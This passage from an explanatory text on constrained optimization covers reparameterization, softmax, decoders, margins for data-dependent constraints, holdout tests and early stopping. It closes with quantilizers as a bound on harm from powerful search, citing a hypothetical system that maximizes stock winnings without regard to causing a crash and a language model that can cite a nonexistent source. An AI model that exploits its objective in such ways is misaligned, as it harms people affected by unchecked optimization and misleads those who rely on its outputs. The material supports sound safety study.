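All of these ranked first far less often than redrawing the mutation. Projection may have done badly because it gives many candidates exactly the same value for a variable. Differential evolution changes a variable by adding differences between candidates, so a variable that is equal throughout the population stops changing. The midpoint repair avoids this, and Boks and colleagues found that with binomial crossover it was rarely the best choice but nearly always a good one.

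### Reparameterization and output layers

Reparameterization lets the search choose a free number u and computes x from it with a formula that can only produce feasible values. For the limit x ≤ 1, one such formula is

x = 1 − eᵘ.

Since eᵘ is positive for every u, x is always below 1. The objective becomes (1 + eᵘ)², which falls as u becomes more negative, so x approaches 1 without reaching it. The slope also flattens, to about 0.02 at x = 0.99, so gradient descent slows down near the solution. The formula x = 1 − u² does reach the limit, at u = 0.

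The softmax function does the same for shares of a whole. It turns any list of numbers u₁, …, uₖ into

pᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + … + e^(uₖ)).

Suppose a budget is split among three departments and u = (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The shares are always positive because exponentials are, and they sum to one because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. A stronger search can therefore try any values of u without overspending the budget.

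A small change to the formula guarantees a minimum share. If every department must get at least 5 percent, 0.05 + 0.85·pᵢ gives 61.5, 25.8 and 12.7 percent. Even without a minimum, the softmax can't give a department exactly zero, so if the best plan closes one, the search can only approach it.

Neural networks often use a softmax as their last layer, which makes the outputs positive and sum to one. A constrained output layer like this enforces its constraint for every input, including inputs not seen in training. Ramirez and colleagues list output layers, reparameterization and projection among the methods that satisfy the constraints at every step of training, but note that modern deep-learning problems often lack the structure these methods need.

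### Decoders

Many discrete problems have no such formula, but a procedure called a decoder can serve the same purpose. It treats the search's candidate as instructions for building a solution and skips any instruction that would break a rule. Suppose a truck can carry 10 tonnes, and the crates weigh 6, 5, 4 and 3 tonnes. The search proposes only an order, and the decoder goes through the crates in that order, loading each one that still fits. Given the order 5, 6, 4, 3, it loads the 5-tonne and 4-tonne crates. Given 6, 5, 4, 3, it loads the 6-tonne and 4-tonne crates, which fill the truck.

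No order can overload the truck. The designer still has to make sure that some order produces the best load, because a badly designed decoder can make good solutions impossible to reach. Small changes to the order can also change the load a lot, which makes it harder for a search to improve step by step. Here, swapping the first two crates changed half the load.

### What can be built in

To build in a property, the designer needs a formula or procedure whose every output has it. Signs, bounds, totals and orderings are usually easy. Adding up positive numbers, for instance, always gives a rising sequence. A physical limit can also be built in if someone can solve its formula for one of the variables. The beam's bending stress is 504,000/(b·t²), so it stays below 30,000 psi if the thickness is

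b = 16.8/t² + eᵘ.

At a height of 8 inches, the first term is 0.2625, the minimum thickness found earlier. If the stress came from a slow simulation instead of a formula, the designer couldn't solve for b. Even with the formula, the beam needs a margin for the formula's error.

Other requirements concern what happens after the search has produced a candidate. A decoder can keep waypoints over an airport out of a drone's flight plan, but it can't stop the wind from carrying the drone there. An output layer can force a language model to fill in a field labeled "source", but it can't ensure that the source exists. Requirements such as "honest" and "not exhausting for the staff" are even harder to build in, because nobody has a complete definition of them.

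### Limits that depend on data

Some limits apply to an average over people or events, which the designer can only estimate from a sample. A company might let a model select at most 10 percent of customers for a special offer. If selecting more would improve the objective, the trained model will select exactly 10 percent of the customers in the training data. The share it selects among all customers is then about as likely to be above 10 percent as below it.

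Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that for smooth problems with one active constraint, the probability that the trained model breaks the true limit approaches one half as the sample grows. More data makes the typical violation smaller but doesn't make violations rarer.

Enforcing a constraint on the training data can do little to enforce it on new data when a model overfits, meaning that it partly memorizes its training data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, trained a neural network on the COMPAS dataset to predict which defendants would reoffend. The constraint limited how far the network's rate of correct positive predictions for any group could exceed the overall rate. Without the constraint, the network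 exceeded this limit by 0.004 on the training data but by 0.046 on new data. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct on the training data, and enforcing it there reduced the excess on new data only to 0.038.

Cotter and colleagues' remedy is to split the data in two, using one half to train the model and the other to set the multipliers. A network may have thousands of parameters it can use to memorize examples, but there is only about one multiplier per constraint, so the multipliers are much less able to memorize their half. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between constraint violation on the second half and on new data doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

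They compared this with using all the data for both purposes, over 100 random splits. The table gives results on new data. A negative violation means the constraint was met with room to spare.

| Dataset | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error rate, one dataset | Error rate, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
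| Income (Adult) | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

The split reduced violations on three of the four datasets but raised the error rate on the same three, partly because the model learned from only half the data. On the business records, neither version met the constraints even on the data used to enforce them, so there was little reason to expect either to meet them on new data.

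Xue and colleagues later tested the two-dataset method on the Adult data and on credit-card records. It met the limit only slightly more often than ordinary training did, and its error rate varied more. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Cotter and colleagues measured the average size of the violation, while Xue and colleagues counted how often a model broke the limit. The models also differed. Cotter and colleagues had deliberately chosen some networks that overfit, whereas Xue and colleagues used a much simpler model on the Adult data. Splitting the data reduces overfitting, but the search still stops exactly at the limit as measured on the second half, so the true value can still fall on the wrong side by chance.

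A margin addresses this directly. Xue and colleagues start from the condition

(average of g in the sample) + z·σ/√n ≤ 0,

where σ is the standard deviation of g between examples, n is the number of examples and z is 1.64 for a 95 percent chance of meeting the true limit. For the special offer, the model could select about 9.5 percent of customers in a sample of 10,000, but only 7.8 percent in a sample of 400.

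This condition is hard to optimize because it is generally not convex, even if the original constraint is. Xue and colleagues therefore require the original constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the training examples. This has almost the same effect in large samples and works with ordinary training methods. On the Adult data, they limited the difference between the share of men and the share of women predicted to have high incomes. Ordinary training broke the limit about half the time. Their method was set to meet the limit between 60 and 95 percent of the time, and it did so about as often as requested. The 95 percent setting raised the error rate by about 2 percent.

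In these tests, the training samples came from the same dataset that served as the true population, so the calculation doesn't cover a company whose customers next year differ from those in its records. It also requires a margin for each constraint, and the margins have to be chosen together because the chance of meeting every constraint falls quickly as the number of constraints grows.

### A final check that never guided the search

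A designer can also keep some data, or a separate test, away from the search until it has finished. The search can't have favored candidates that benefit from errors in a test it never used, so an ordinary margin is enough to cover those errors. In the two-dataset method, the search has already used the data used to set the multipliers, so Cotter and colleagues measured violations on a third set.

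The check becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of passing a model that breaks the limit. If a team submits up to 20 different models that break the limit, stopping when one passes, and their chances are independent, the risk that one passes is 64 percent. The team has then used the test data to select a model, even though it didn't train any model on them. Cotter and colleagues similarly warn that using validation data to choose settings can lead to overfitting.

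The team can decide in advance how many times it may use the test and make each use stricter. To keep the total risk to 5 percent over 20 attempts, it must limit the chance of passing a model that violates the constraint to 0.25 percent per attempt, which raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors. This works if the team learns only whether a model passed. If it also sees the scores, it can use them to tune the next model to the test, and the test will then be reliable again only with fresh data.

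Fresh data doesn't expose a flaw in the checker. New landing scenarios run through Feldt's simulator would have produced the same error, but a different simulator or a physical test might have caught it.

### Stopping the search early

The designer can also leave the limit as it is and restrain the search. Early stopping ends the search before it has fully optimized the objective. In the random-sampling model from earlier, stopping after 9 candidates leaves an average margin of 0.1 without the designer having to calculate one, though the margin varies from run to run.

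Early stopping helps only if the search reaches the dangerous candidates late. It backfires when the penalty multiplier rises during the search, because that search starts outside the limit and moves toward it, so stopping early can leave it in violation. With learned scores, the dangerous candidates usually do come late, because true quality tends to rise before it falls. But the training score doesn't show when true quality peaks, so choosing when to stop requires a more reliable measurement of quality, and each use of that measurement makes it less useful as a final check.

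### Quantilizers

Early stopping does not bound the harm a search can do, since even a short search may jump to a bad candidate. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a method that does provide such a bound, in a 2016 workshop paper. As an example of the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without considering whether it might cause a crash.

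A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as those competent people take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by the objective, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the best 1 percent of what people would do.

The bound takes three steps:

1. Keeping only a share q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, and all other actions get zero. So the new probability Q(a) of any action a is at most D(a)/q.
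2. If the harm h(a) is never negative, then Q(a)·h(a) ≤ D(a)·h(a)/q for every action.
3. Adding this up over all actions shows that the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D.

If people break a rule once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 breaks it at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every violation is among the top-scoring 1 percent of actions. The calculation doesn't use a definition of harm, so it covers rules that nobody has written down. The bound stays the same even if a faster computer identifies the top 1 percent more accurately.

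The cap on each action's probability is stricter than a penalty on divergence. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, a model raised the probability of a worthless answer from one in a billion to 1 percent with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to at most one in 10 million.

The price is performance. If the quality of the trusted actions is normally distributed, the average gain over D depends on q as follows.

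| Share kept, q | Average gain, in standard deviations | Violation rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |

Each row multiplies the permitted harm by ten but adds less to quality than the row before. The best of a million draws would average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A quantilizer also rarely finds things that people would almost never try, and finding such things is often the reason for using a powerful search.

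The main objection is that the guarantee depends on how rarely the trusted distribution produces harmful actions. If people break the rule once in 100 actions, the bound at q = 0.01 is 100 percent, which rules out nothing. Using uniformly random actions instead does not by itself make the distribution safer. In practice, the trusted distribution would probably come from a model trained to imitate people, and it would include that model's mistakes. If the model does something harmful once in 1,000 actions that no person would do, the bound at q = 0.01 rises from zero to 10 percent.

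The bound also weakens over a sequence of choices. A system that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under D. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but there may be far too many plans to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.
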